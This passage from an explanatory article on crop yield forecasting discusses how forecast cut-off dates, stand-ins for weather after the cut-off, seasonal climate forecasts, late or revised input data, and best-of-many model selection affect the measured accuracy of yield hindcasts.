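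In Algeria, mid-season falls around 1 March, when the best model was still no better in practice than the average yield of other years. A mid-season forecast would therefore have been of almost no use to an early-warning service there, whatever its relative error.

Some fitted models in the benchmark also got worse when given more of the season's data. For maize, TabICL's error was at least 1.4 points higher at the end of the season than at mid-season in a quarter of the countries. Each country has only five test years, so some of these increases must be due to chance.

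### Accuracy and time to act

A forecast made at harvest is the most accurate but comes too late for most decisions, so the CY-Bench software offers several cut-offs. A mid-season forecast still lets farmers adjust their management. A quarter-of-season forecast, made when 75% of the season has passed, often coincides with physiological maturity, when the grain stops gaining weight. By then farmers can do little to change the yield, but traders and governments can still arrange storage or imports. The early-April cut-off in South Africa is of this kind.

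The choice can be put in numbers. Suppose a government adjusts its grain imports to the forecast, and the cost of a wrong quantity grows with the square of the error. A forecast then saves an amount proportional to the variance it explains. Suppose also that ships need time, so that the share of this saving still within reach shrinks as harvest approaches. With the variances from the invented region:

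| Forecast after | Variance explained | Share still within reach | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early growth | 0.04 | 90% | 0.04 |
| Flowering | 0.29 | 70% | 0.20 |
| Grain filling | 0.44 | 30% | 0.13 |
| Harvest | 0.48 | 0% | 0 |

The best single date is just after flowering, although the error is then 0.56 t/ha and would fall to 0.40 t/ha by the end of grain filling. A government whose neighbour delivers quickly might still have 80% within reach after grain filling. The product would then be 0.35, so the government would do better to wait.

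Most agencies can issue an early forecast and revise it, as MARS does, with errors that tend to shrink towards harvest. They need a hindcast to show the error at each date on which someone has to make a decision. A skilful weather forecast for the following weeks can also recover some of the accuracy lost by forecasting early.

### One date, different crop stages

A cut-off of 10 May is the same day every year for the forecaster but not for the crop. Plants develop faster in warm weather, and agronomists track their progress by adding up daily temperatures. Suppose wheat in some region flowers when the daily means since 1 March add up to 800 degree-days:

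| Spring | Mean temperature | Days to flowering | Flowering date | Crop on 10 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 12.5 °C | 64 | 4 May | 6 days past flowering |
| Normal | 11 °C | 73 | 13 May | 3 days before |
| Cool | 10 °C | 80 | 20 May | 10 days before |

Such differences matter because a few days around flowering can determine a large part of the yield. *Different grain-filling rates explain grain-weight differences along the wheat ear* cites an experiment in which moving a spell of heat from six days before flowering to four days before changed floret fertility by a factor of two. A model that receives only "maximum temperature, first week of May" would get the same input in both cases. A low greenness reading on 10 May is similarly ambiguous, because the crop may be damaged or may be healthy but running late.

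The score for a fixed date therefore averages over different tasks. If half the years are warm and half are cool, the forecaster in the invented region has seen the flowering weather only in the warm years. The best possible squared error is 0.31 in the warm years and about 0.56 in the cool ones. The hindcast's root-mean-square error over all years would be 0.66 t/ha, which is too high for the warm years and too low for the cool ones.

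Stating the cut-off as a share of the season solves this only if the season's dates vary from year to year. CY-Bench's crop calendars give each place one fixed start and end date and no flowering dates, so its mid-season cut-off is in effect another calendar date. Measuring the share against each year's true end of season would be worse, because nobody knows that date in May. A forecaster can instead add up the heat from sowing to the cut-off, estimate the crop's stage from it, and use that stage as an input. Growth simulations already do this, which is one reason the biomass indicator of Lecerf and colleagues gave more consistent results across European countries than calendar-based weather totals did.

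### Comparing scores from different dates

Because the error depends so much on the cut-off date, differences in date partly determine how models tested at different dates rank. Mello and colleagues compare their full-season error for Brazilian soybeans, 149 kg/ha, with results from four earlier studies. One study's system forecasts before the season starts and has an error of 386 kg/ha. Another has errors of 400 to 500 kg/ha at 60, 90 and 120 days after sowing. Mello and colleagues present the comparison as context and say it is not like for like, but a reader skimming the errors could still conclude that the new model is more than twice as accurate as the pre-season system. The new model's September forecast, with an error of 251 kg/ha, would be a closer match for that system, though the studies also differ in their regions and tests.

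The fourth study is a fair comparison because it covers the same seasons at the same stage and also leaves out one year at a time. It reports a relative error of 4.8% for the national yield, against 5.3% for the new model. Unlike the new model, it used satellite data and hand-built drought and heat indicators.

Skill scores from different dates are not directly comparable, even after dividing by a baseline, because a baseline built from past yields stays the same all season while the forecast gains data. A skill of 0.5 in the middle of the season is therefore much harder to achieve than 0.5 at harvest. The ranking of two methods can also change with the date. In Algeria, weather data and greenness data gave similar accuracy at the start of the season, but greenness data was clearly better by April. Their scores in May would therefore not help someone choose between them for a January forecast.

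## What stands in for the weather after the cut-off

On 1 May, a forecaster working on a July wheat harvest has weather data up to the end of April and nothing for flowering or grain filling. A crop simulation needs daily weather right up to harvest, so the forecaster has to supply the missing months from somewhere. A regression can run without them, but it still rests on an assumption about what they will bring. Forecasters deal with the gap in four ways:

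| Treatment | In a regression | In a crop simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the future out | Fit the equation only to inputs up to the cut-off | Stop at the cut-off and relate the simulated biomass or soil moisture to yield |
| Use weather from past years | Insert the average, or each past year in turn | Continue the run once with each past year's weather |
| Let current anomalies persist | Repeat the last month's anomaly in the months ahead | Shift normal daily weather by the last month's anomaly |
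| Use a weather or climate forecast | Insert the forecast values, or refit the equation to them | Continue the run once with each version of the forecast |

### What each treatment assumes

Take a regression with two inputs, the weather before the cut-off (P) and the weather after it (F). Both are departures from normal, scaled to a standard deviation of one:

yield = a + bP + cF + error

Suppose the yield equation is a + bP + cF, where P and F are the weather before and after the cut-off, each measured in standard deviations from its average. If the weather after the cut-off is assumed to be average, F is zero and the forecast is a + bP. If the earlier weather is assumed to persist, F equals P and the forecast is a + (b + c)P. A weather forecast can also provide an estimate of F. The last option is to leave F out and refit the equation with P alone. The coefficient on P then becomes b +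 cr, where r is the correlation between P and F, so the refitted equation already includes as much persistence as past seasons showed.

Using a stand-in for F without scaling it down can give a larger error than assuming average weather. If the stand-in also has a standard deviation of one, and its correlation with the real F is r, its expected squared error is 2(1 − r). Assuming average weather gives an error of 1, so the stand-in does worse when r is below 0.5. Multiplying the stand-in by r first, as a refitted regression does in effect, reduces its error to 1 − r².

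| Correlation with the weather to come | Error at full strength | Error after multiplying by r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

At full strength, a stand-in with a correlation below 0.5 is worse than assuming average weather.

Using average weather in a simulation can give a misleading forecast, because crop responses to weather can be curved or have thresholds. Suppose a crop yields 3.0 t/ha if at least 100 mm of rain falls after the cut-off, and loses 0.02 t/ha for every millimetre short of that. In four past years, the rest of the season brought 40, 80, 120 and 160 mm. The average is 100 mm, which gives a forecast of 3.0 t/ha. Running the simulation separately for each year gives 1.8, 2.6, 3.0 and 3.0 t/ha, with a mean of 2.6. The separate runs also show how low the yield could still fall. In a hindcast, the forecaster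 must exclude the test year's own weather from these runs.

### A replay inside a replay

Replaying a climate forecast takes more work. To hindcast the 2010 harvest from 1 May, the forecaster needs the forecast that today's climate model would have made on that date, so the weather centre must first replay its own model. Many yield studies use SEAS5, the seasonal system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which forecasts seven months ahead. The nested hindcast then works like this:

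1. Collect the observed weather up to 30 April 2010.
2. Take the SEAS5 replay that starts on 1 May 2010. It has 25 members, which are runs of the same model from slightly different starting conditions.
3. Correct each member for the model's usual error at that time of year and that lead. If runs started in May are on average 1 °C too cool in July, add 1 °C to July.
4. Attach each member to the observed weather and run the crop model 25 times.
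5. Compare the mean and spread of the 25 yields with the reported yield.

In an early example, *Probabilistic simulations of crop yield over western India* (2005), Challinor, Slingo and colleagues simulated groundnut yields for 1987 to 1998. For each season, they ran their crop model on 63 replayed climate runs, nine from each of seven climate models. Each climate run lasted six months, so they could keep the May run for the whole season or switch to a new one on 1 August, which meant joining May and August runs more or less arbitrarily. The hindcasts had skill in predicting crop failure, especially severe failure, but less in placing a year in the lower, middle or upper third of yields. The average of all 63 simulated yields was at least as accurate as a single run on reanalysis weather, a reconstruction of the past from observations, probably because averaging cancelled some of the errors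 in the individual runs.

A climate replay can have fewer members than the live forecasts it represents. ECMWF lists 25 members for SEAS5 replays of 1981 to 2016 and 51 for live forecasts. This has little effect on the average forecast. If the members vary as much as the real weather, the squared error of a mean of M members is proportional to 1 + 1/M, which is 1.04 for 25 members and 1.02 for 51. The difference matters more for estimated probabilities of rare events, which depend on only a few members.

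The data used to start the forecasts may matter more. Live SEAS5 forecasts start from ECMWF's operational analysis, because the ERA-Interim reanalysis used for the replays was not available in time. The ECMWF documentation also lists different ocean analyses for the two. Such choices affect accuracy, as the replays of ECMWF's shorter-range system improved when ECMWF switched them from ERA-Interim to the newer ERA5. A yield hindcast can therefore use weather forecasts that are somewhat better or worse than those an agency will receive live.

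According to Stockdale (2026), ECMWF plans to narrow one of these differences by using the same land system to prepare the starting data for both replays and live forecasts in the successor to SEAS5. The ensembles may still differ in size, since Stockdale (2025), in *Seasonal forecasting*, describes live ensembles of 101 members. A centre makes far fewer live forecasts than replays, so enlarging only the live ensembles takes relatively little extra computing.

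### Persistence and seasonal forecasts in Spain

Bento, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Persistence versus dynamical seasonal forecasts of cereal crop yields*, compared two of the treatments on wheat and barley in two Spanish regions, each made up of five provinces. They had 26 harvests, from 1994 to 2019. For each crop and region they chose inputs from 27 candidates, covering monthly rainfall and maximum and minimum temperature from October to June. The equation for wheat in the northern region was

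yield anomaly = −0.34 × March temperature − 0.36 × May temperature + 0.53 × April rainfall

with maximum temperatures and all quantities in standard deviations. April rainfall appeared in all four equations.

They then made forecasts on the first day of each month from January to June. They used reanalysis weather for the months already past. For the months ahead, they used either the average of the 25 SEAS5 members or persistence, which carries forward the anomaly from the month before the forecast. On 1 March, for example, the persistence version used February's rainfall anomaly for April.

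Averaged over the issue months, SEAS5 lowered the root mean square error by about 6% for both crops in the north, and by 16% for wheat and 9% for barley in the south. But when forecasting only whether the yield would be below normal, persistence did about as well as SEAS5 overall, and better in the south in April. Both methods had little skill in the north before April.

But persistence is a weak benchmark. In January, none of the northern wheat equation's three inputs has been observed, so persistence fills them all with December's anomalies. If these anomalies are unrelated to each other and to the coming yield, the forecast's error is about 1.33 standard deviations, compared with 1 for always forecasting the average yield. A 6% improvement would only lower the error to 1.25. Bento and colleagues did not report a comparison with average weather, so their percentages don't show that SEAS5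 was worth using in winter.

The design may also have limited how well SEAS5 performed. Bento and colleagues standardised the forecast anomalies and put them into equations fitted to observed weather, so an uncertain forecast carried as much weight as a measurement. SEAS5 rainfall correlated significantly with observed rainfall mainly in the month of issue. With 27 years of data, a correlation of 0.38 is significant, but a forecast given full weight needs a correlation above 0.5 to be more accurate than assuming average weather. Refitting the equations to past SEAS5 forecasts would have let the regression give the forecasts less weight.

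### Wheat forecasts issued in May

A later study of the US Great Plains did train its model on forecast weather. In *Wheat yield forecasts with seasonal climate models and long short-term memory networks*, Zachow, Ofori-Ampofo and colleagues predicted winter wheat yields by county in six states from South Dakota to Texas. Their neural network processed the season in 16-day steps. At the start of each month from January to June, it received observations to date and SEAS5 forecasts of temperature and rainfall for the next four steps, about two months. A second version received only the observations. The team trained both versions on harvests up to 2017, used 2018 to 2020 to choose settings, and tested on 774 county yields from 2021 to 2023.

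| Forecast | Mean square error, (t/ha)² |
|---|---|
| Average of the previous three years | 0.67 |
| Observations to 1 May | about 0.67 |
| Observations to 1 May and SEAS5 | 0.60 |
| Observations to 16 May | 0.65 |
| Observations to 3 July | 0.47 |
| Observations for the whole season | 0.46 |

Adding SEAS5 did not help from January to March. It helped slightly in April and most in May, about three months before harvest, when it cut the squared error by 10%. In June, it made the forecasts slightly worse. The May improvement raised skill relative to the three-year average from about zero to 0.10, compared with 0.31 when using observations of the whole season.

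Zachow and colleagues suggest that a weather forecast of only 16 days could bring such a gain. They shuffled the inputs for each time step in turn among the test cases and measured how much the error rose, but they did not test a 16-day forecast on its own. According to the paper's discussion, the model's 1 May forecast depended most on the first step of SEAS5 weather, but according to the abstract, it depended most on the second half of May. A 16-day forecast issued on 1 May would end just as that period began.

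The table also gives reason to doubt that SEAS5 weather for the first 16 days produced the gain. If it had, observing those days should have helped at least as much, yet observations to 16 May reduced the error only to 0.65. The later forecast steps may have contributed, or the gain may be partly due to chance, since the test covers only three seasons. Running the model with a single forecast step would resolve much of this uncertainty.

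In the EU, Zachow and colleagues used four-week weather forecasts to correct the wheat yield forecasts that MARS issued in May. They averaged the predicted temperature and rainfall over the four weeks and added an index of drought in the preceding two months. When they used observed weather as a perfect forecast, the correction reduced the average error in 16 of 24 countries. With real weather forecasts, it reduced the error in ten, and in eight of those it also improved the yield forecast in more than half the years. The mean absolute error fell from 0.39 to 0.30 t/ha in Spain and from 0.74 to 0.64 t/ha in Slovakia.

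Some of that gain may have nothing to do with future weather. The correction could also use the past drought index and the MARS figure itself, and so remove errors that MARS tends to repeat. Fitting the same correction without the four-week forecast would show how much the forecast contributes.

### Forecasts before sowing

Before sowing there is no crop to observe, so any skill must come from the climate forecast or from water stored in the soil. Wageningen University & Research's *Foodshed Information Service*, which is still in beta, issues yield forecasts for Ghana, Kenya and Zimbabwe zero to two months before sowing. It covers ten crops or crop groups, including maize, rice and groundnuts, and feeds SEAS5 climate forecasts into the LPJmL crop simulation. A seven-month climate forecast issued two months before sowing covers only the first five months after sowing.

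The FIS hindcasts run from 1994 to 2023. Because each forecast is a set of possible yields, the service scores probabilities as well as single numbers:

- The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) divides yields into low, normal and high thirds and compares the forecast probabilities with the outcome. Being wrong by two categories costs more than being wrong by one.
- The continuous ranked probability skill score (CRPSS) does the same over the whole range of yields. It rewards forecasts that are narrow and centred near the outcome.
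- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that the forecast gave a higher probability of low yield in a randomly chosen bad year than in a randomly chosen other year. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a forecast gives 60% to a low yield, 30% to a normal one and 10% to a high one. The ranked score squares the differences between the cumulative probabilities and the outcome. If the yield is low, it is

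(0.6 − 1)² + (0.9 − 1)² = 0.17

A forecast that gives each category a one-third chance scores 0.56, so the skill is 1 − 0.17/0.56, or about 0.7. If the yield had been high, the forecast would have scored 1.17 and its skill would have been −1.1. In practice, forecasters average the scores over all years before calculating skill.

A system can do well on one score and badly on another. Suppose it gives a 70% chance of low yield before every bad year and 60% before every other year. Its AUC is perfect, but only a third of years are bad, so its probabilities are far too high, and their mean squared error is worse than that of a constant 33% forecast. An agency could use such a system as an alarm by setting a threshold between 60% and 70%, but it should not take the percentages literally.

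The Wageningen results seem to be partly of this kind. *From seasonal climate forecasts to a crop yield early warning system* (Saldivia Gonzatti, Paparrizos and Biemans, 2026) reports that skill over the full range of yields is often limited, but that the forecasts can still distinguish adverse years from others in several combinations of crop and region. Skill varies widely with crop, region and lead time, and the abstract does not list the successful combinations.

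Atiah, Garcia Bendito and Muthoni (2025), in *Evaluating Seasonal Rainfall Forecast Gridded Models over Sub-Saharan Africa*, found ECMWF's seasonal rainfall forecasts reliable mainly in West Africa and poor in East Africa. This suggests the forecasts may be more useful in Ghana than in Kenya. However, they did not correct the forecasts for bias, whereas the Wageningen team does.

Isolated successes may also be due to chance. Ten crops, three countries and three lead times make up to 90 national combinations, and if none had any skill, four or five would still pass a test at the 5% level. Using several scores creates more chances for a false success. In the Wageningen thesis *Towards Seasonal Forecasting of Maize Yield in eastern Africa*, Ogutu warns that applying many metrics to one attribute of a forecast leads to weak conclusions about predictability.

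### Agreement with a simulation

According to Wageningen University & Research's *Methodology*, the service calculates RPSS and CRPSS against an LPJmL reference simulation and uses reported yields only for the correlations. A high RPSS would therefore mean that LPJmL produces much the same yields with forecast weather as in the reference run, but those yields could still differ from what farmers harvested. In the CY-Bench benchmark, LPJmL tracked year-to-year changes in maize yields only weakly.

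The total error has two parts. Write y for the reported yield, s for the simulated yield with observed weather and f for the simulated yield with forecast weather:

f − y = (f − s) + (s − y)

Comparing f with s measures only the first part of the error, which comes from the weather forecast. It leaves out the crop model's own error, s − y.

In a recent study of Thai oil palms, most of the error in predicted yields remained when reanalysis weather replaced the seasonal forecast. Jantaraprasit, Promchote and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning–coupled APSIM model pipeline for projected oil palm yield*, combined a growth simulation with a random forest. For each year, they joined observed weather up to 5 April to a US seasonal forecast for the rest of the year. Across most of the growing area, the resulting yields differed from those with reanalysis weather by less than 0.8 t/ha (root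 mean square). Against the yields that farms reported, the error was 5.71 t/ha (27% of the mean) with the forecast and 5.52 t/ha with reanalysis weather.

If the two parts are uncorrelated, their squares add up, and the forecast weather accounts for only about 7% of the squared error at the farms, so a perfect weather forecast would hardly have helped. This is largely because the random forest used weather from one to three years earlier, with the previous year's sunshine the most influential input. Most of the weather used to predict an annual yield was therefore the same in both runs. Jantaraprasit and colleagues describe the forecasts as reliable up to eight months ahead, but the farm results support only the narrower conclusion that replacing observed weather with forecasts added little to the model's already large errors.

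Running the crop model twice is still useful for deciding what to improve. Doi, Sakurai and Iizumi (2020), in *Seasonal Predictability of Four Major Crop Yields Worldwide*, did this with three-month climate forecasts for 2000 to 2010 and compared both runs with yield data. For maize, rice and winter wheat, climate forecast errors contributed noticeably to the yield errors in many places. For soybeans and spring wheat, most of the error came from the crop model, so better climate forecasts alone would improve the yield forecasts little.

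### When a weather forecast adds something

A weather forecast can remove only the part of the yield variance that comes from the weather it predicts. If a stage of growth contributes a variance v, and the forecast of that stage's weather effect has a correlation r with the real effect, a well-fitted model gains v × r². These are the gains for the invented region used earlier, in (t/ha)²:

| Stage ahead | Variance it contributes | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 0.2 |
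|---|---|---|---|
| Early growth | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Flowering | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.010 |
| Grain filling | 0.15 | 0.038 | 0.006 |
| Harvest | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

A weather forecast for the period after the cut-off greatly improves the yield forecast only if it is accurate for a stage when the crop is sensitive to weather, such as flowering. A fairly good forecast for early growth helps no more than a poor one for flowering.

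The Great Plains results fit this pattern. Wheat there forms its ears in May. The SEAS5 forecasts issued in April covered May but had no skill in predicting temperature in any of the six states. Those issued in May had skill for temperature in all six and for rainfall in four. In June, temperature forecasts were still skilful in most states, but the crop was maturing, and greenness and soil moisture already reflected much of the weather that had shaped the yield.

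Even an accurate weather forecast is of little use if the yield model has not learned how the crop responds. Between mid-May and mid-June 2016, rainfall on French wheat fields was more than two standard deviations above normal. Zachow and colleagues gave their EU model the observed figures for those weeks, and it still missed the crop failure. None of its 17 training seasons had been nearly as wet, and the model had no data on the plant diseases that worsened the losses.

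## Information that a replay has and a live forecast lacks

A forecaster replaying the 2010 season can delete every row of data dated after 1 May and still use information that nobody had on that date. Some of the remaining rows were not published until mid-May, and others have been revised since. The forecaster may also have drawn the crop map, cleaned the yield record and chosen the model already knowing the results of every harvest, including 2010's.

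### Inputs that arrive late

Archives usually file a value under the day it describes, which can be well before anyone could download it. In *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, Alfalah (2026) measured how often this misleads researchers who study the British electricity market, where traders must bid by a fixed hour and rely on weather-driven forecasts of wind, sunshine and demand. The study covers 128,656 archived forecasts from ten weather-model set-ups. For six of the set-ups, at one of two daily deadlines, the latest forecast started before the deadline was not yet available to traders on more than 99% of days. Forecasts built on ECMWF weather, for example, came out 5.4 to 6.7 hours after their nominal start. The effect of this leakage on apparent accuracy ranged from a 9% loss to a 24% gain, so no standard discount can correct for it.

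A delay of a few hours hardly matters to a monthly yield forecast, but some crop data arrive weeks late. According to Kallenberg and colleagues, AgERA5, the reanalysis weather dataset in CY-Bench, has a lag of about two weeks. A live forecast made on 1 May with AgERA5 could therefore use weather data only up to mid-April. GLEAM, one alternative dataset they considered for soil moisture, is typically updated once a year.

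How much a two-week data delay raises the forecast error depends on the crop's stage. In the invented region used earlier, flowering contributes a variance of 0.25 (t/ha)², and the best possible error just after flowering is 0.56 t/ha. If flowering lasts 30 days and each day contributes equally and independently, missing the last 14 days of data raises the best possible error by 17%, to 0.65 t/ha. The same delay during a 30-day period of early growth raises the error by less than 2%.

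Researchers can build the delay into the test. In *Agent-Based Post-Hoc Correction of Agricultural Yield Forecasts* (2026), the models predict weekly harvests and receive harvest figures only up to two weeks before the forecast week. A yield hindcast can similarly stop its weather data two weeks before the forecast date, or fill the gap with the short-range weather forecast that the live system would use.

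AgERA5 data go back to 1979, but no one could have downloaded them in 2010. A replay of 2010 can still reasonably use them to estimate how today's system would have handled that season, provided that the live system uses the same dataset and the replay includes today's delay before new data become available.

Official yields can be late too. South Africa's final figures for a harvest come out in the next calendar year, so a forecaster in early April may have only an estimate of the previous harvest. This matters most for models that rely on past yields. If yields scatter randomly around a straight trend, a line fitted to the previous 12 harvests has an expected error about 6% higher when the latest harvest is missing, because it is fitted to 11 points and extended two years ahead instead of one. The effect is larger for the baseline that repeats last year's yield. If yields drift up and down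 by independent steps, using the yield from two years ago instead raises that baseline's error by 41%.

Some inputs are published only when the yield being forecast is published. *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings* warns against using a national "cereals" figure to predict the yield of a country's dominant cereal. If rice makes up 90% of the cereal figure, and the yield of the other cereals varies independently and as much as rice yield does, the correlation between rice yield and the cereal figure is 0.99. A model given the same year's cereal yield would score very well in a replay, but that figure isn't available before harvest. The previous year's cereal yield is a legitimate input if it was published by the cut-off date.

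### Greenness values that change for three months

Clouds hide fields from satellites for days or weeks. A researcher working years later can estimate a field's greenness on 31 March by fitting a smooth curve to values from clear images taken before and after that date. A live forecaster has only the earlier images and must extrapolate from them.

Seguini, Klisch and colleagues (2026), in *Global near real-time 500 m 10 d FPAR dataset*, describe the series that the Joint Research Centre uses for crop monitoring and yield forecasting. It records fPAR, the share of the sunlight usable for photosynthesis that plants absorb, for every ten-day period since 2000. The first estimate uses images from the preceding 190 days. The system updates it every ten days, four times in all, and produces a final value 90 days after the first. These are the newest versions that a user would have had on 11 January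 2025:

| Period described | Newest version |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 October 2024 | Final value |
| 11 October to 30 November | Fourth update |
| 1 to 10 December | Third update |
| 11 to 20 December | Second update |
| 21 to 31 December | First update |
| 1 to 10 January 2025 | First estimate |

The European Union's Copernicus land service revises its greenness data on a similar schedule. It publishes a first estimate within 48 hours and updates it after one, two and six ten-day periods (HYGEOS, *New CLMS global vegetation properties products*).

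Seguini and colleagues compared the versions over 19 years and found that the differences from the final values were already small by the second update. Errors were largest in the tropics and the far north, where clouds or snow persist. The first estimate was slightly too high on average, but individual errors could be much larger. For one field in Portugal in early 2022, the first estimate was far above the final value and close to the long-term average. In March, the first estimate was too low because the recent images were poor, and the next update nearly removed the error.

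The Portuguese case points to a risk for early warning. When clear images are missing, the system assumes that greenness changes as in an average year. It also limits how far the estimate can move in ten days. These rules prevent wild values but can make a failing crop look healthier than it is. They don't always hide unusual seasons, since the early estimates picked up an exceptionally early green-up at the same site the following year.

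A replay can easily use the final values by mistake. The public series from the older MODIS satellite instruments, which covers 2000 to 2023, contains only final values, though earlier versions are available on request. If someone downloads the series and cuts it off at 31 March, the remaining values still draw on images from April, May and June. For a South African maize forecast in early April, every greenness value since 1 January, half of the season's total, would still have been provisional. Those values include the March peak, which was TabPFN's most important maize input after the yield trend in Sabo and colleagues' hindcasts.

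The series from the newer VIIRS instruments keeps all six versions from July 2018 onwards, but the versions for dates before July 2023 are not records of what users had at the time. Seguini's team produced them later by rerunning the calculation without the later images, and one sample file for early May 2023 was created on 25 March 2024. The limits on ten-day changes come from data for 2003 to 2021, so a simulated estimate for 2010 still contains some information from later seasons, though probably very little compared with what leaks in from final values.

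### When a small revision matters

Forecasters often convert greenness into an anomaly by subtracting the average for that time of year and dividing by the standard deviation across years:

Z = (greenness − average) / standard deviation

An error of 0.02 in greenness changes the standardized anomaly, Z, by 0.2 where the standard deviation of greenness is 0.10, but by 0.67 where it is 0.03. Meroni, Fasbender and colleagues (2019), in *Near real-time vegetation anomaly detection with MODIS NDVI*, studied anomalies for this reason. They found large errors in the earliest estimates, which later updates efficiently reduced.

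The effect on a yield forecast can be worked out for a simple case. Let the final greenness value explain half the variance in yield, and let the error of the early value be unrelated to both yield and final greenness. If v is the variance of that error divided by the year-to-year variance of greenness, the skill relative to the average yield is 0.5 in a replay on final values. In live use it is 0.5 × (1 − v) for a model fitted to final values, and 0.5 / (1 + v) for one fitted to early values. With a typical error of 0.02, this gives:

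| Standard deviation of greenness | Replay on final values | Live, fitted to final values | Live, fitted to early values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Where greenness varies little from year to year, the replay overstates live skill considerably. Fitting the model to early values recovers part of the lost skill, because the regression then gives the uncertain input less weight. This fitting requires an archive of early values for every past season.

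According to Meroni and colleagues, agencies generally calculate anomalies by comparing an early value with averages taken from final values. Kenya's drought authority is an exception and takes both from the same version of the data. Neither method was always more accurate in the researchers' tests, which covered anomalies and drought alerts but not yield forecasts. They could not use NASA's fastest greenness data because they needed the full history, and NASA offers those data only as a rolling archive.

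### How much revised data flattered a COVID-19 forecast

Direct comparisons of archived and final data are hard to find for crop yields, but epidemiologists have made a nearly direct one. Google researchers replayed weekly forecasts of US COVID-19 hospital admissions for the 2024/25 season. Their system's average error score was 11% lower than that of the combined forecast from teams that had submitted predictions live to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The score penalises both misses and needlessly wide ranges.

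The live teams had worked with provisional admissions, while the replay used the corrected figures. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much the last available figure later changed:

| Later change in the last figure | Share of forecasts | Replay's error score relative to the CDC forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
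| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The replay had no advantage where later revisions hardly changed the figure. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of the total gain. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually all of the gain. The evidence is strong but indirect. Weeks with large revisions may differ in other ways, and some gain remained where revisions were only 1 to 5%. Rerunning the system on archived provisional data would show whether they are right.

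The result does not mean that the forecasting method was poor. A substantially revised version competed live in 2025/26 and led the rankings for all three diseases it covered. Yield forecasters can look for the same problem by sorting their hindcasts by how much the inputs were later revised, and checking whether the model's advantage over a baseline grows with the size of the revisions.

### Crop maps, calendars and cleaned yields

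A forecaster calculates a province's greenness by averaging only the pixels where a map shows the crop growing, so the choice of map affects every input. Researchers usually make yearly crop maps after the season from images of the whole season, as Sabo and colleagues point out, so a live forecaster doesn't have the current year's map.

A crop map made after harvest can reveal part of the result. For example, if 80% of a province's maize fields have a greenness of 0.6 in March and the other 20% are failing at 0.2, the map may omit the failed fields and give an average of 0.6. A live forecaster using last year's map would get 0.52. If the official yield counts only harvested land, the later map matches it better, so the replay overstates the skill of a live forecast. If the official yield counts all sown land, as Algeria's does, omitting the failed fields makes the replayed forecast worse.

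Sabo and colleagues avoided this by using one fixed maize map for all years and all three crops. CY-Bench and the Algerian study also use fixed maps. A recent map applied to 2003 contains some information about where farmers planted later, but it mostly adds noise, because it includes fields that grew something else in 2003. Using a fixed map is therefore more likely to lower the measured skill than to inflate it.

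Using average crop calendars gives a replay almost no advantage over a live forecast. Meroni and colleagues used the same average season for every year in Algeria. In a 17-year average, one season that ended 20 days late moves the mean end date by little more than a day, which makes no difference to monthly inputs.

Removing odd yields from the record can matter more. If 19 hindcasts each miss by 0.4 t/ha and the twentieth misses by 1.6, the root mean square error is 0.53 t/ha. Deleting the twentieth harvest as an outlier lowers it to 0.40. Researchers often judge outliers against a trend through all the years, so later harvests affect which earlier ones look implausible. A sudden rise in 2015 looks like an error if yields fall back in 2016, but like progress if they stay high. A forecaster working before the 2016 harvest could not have known which it was.

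Kallenberg and colleagues removed yields that didn't equal production divided by area. This check is sound because it doesn't depend on other years. They also removed zeros. A zero often means a missing report, but it can mean a total crop failure, and deleting it would take the most important case out of the test. The safest rule is to clean the training years as strictly as one likes, using only what was known at the time, and to drop a test year only when there is evidence that its figure is wrong.

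### Picking the best of many models

When several models are equally good, the one that scores best does so by chance, and its advantage won't carry over to the next season. The expected size of that advantage depends on the number of models and on how much their scores vary by chance. If 84 model configurations all have a true error of 30%, and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the lowest measured error will be about 26.3% on average.

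In practice the scores are not independent, because every configuration faces the same seasons and many use similar inputs. If each pair of scores has a correlation ρ, the expected advantage of the winner shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

| Correlation between scores | Expected score of the best of 84 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.3% |
| 0.5 | 27.4% |
| 0.9 | 28.8% |

The winner's score is also less misleading when the models really differ in accuracy, because part of its lead is then real. If the models' true errors had a standard deviation of 3 points and the scores were independent, the winner's score would be too low by about 1.6 points instead of 3.7.

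The number 84 is the count of input combinations in the Algerian study. In each group of seven, six differ only in the share of inputs that an automatic selector keeps, and the inner loop of the nested test chooses that share without using the test year. That left 24 input options for each of six methods, or 144 configurations a month. Meroni and colleagues picked the best of these by its province-level error on the outer test years and reported that same error as its accuracy, so nesting did not keep the test years out of this last choice.

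This matters little for some of their results and a good deal for others. The province-level errors in May were:

| Crop | Best configuration | Peak greenness | Null model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 30.3% | 35.0% | 44.2% |
| Soft wheat | 29.6% | 33.4% | 39.8% |
| Durum wheat | 25.9% | 27.1% | 33.8% |

For durum wheat, the best machine learning configuration beat peak greenness by 1.2 points, about what luck alone would produce in the example with a correlation of 0.9. It beat the null model by far more, and for barley the margins over both peak greenness and the null model were also far larger than 1.2 points. Selection could therefore account for machine learning's whole advantage over peak greenness in durum wheat, but probably not in barley.

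The remedy takes almost no extra computing. The inner loop has already produced a validation error for every configuration, so for each test year the forecaster can pick the configuration with the lowest validation error and score only that one. The chosen configuration may differ from year to year, and the final score covers the whole selection process.

Sabo and colleagues report doing this for South Africa, testing 96 configurations for each of 14 sets of inputs. They also name a single best configuration for each crop. If they chose it by averaging validation errors over all the rounds, some hindsight remains, because the 2015 harvest, for example, serves as validation data in every round that tests another year. The effect should be smaller than if they had chosen directly on test scores. Default TabPFN involved no such choice, so the tuned model's small lead over it for maize may partly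 reflect selection.

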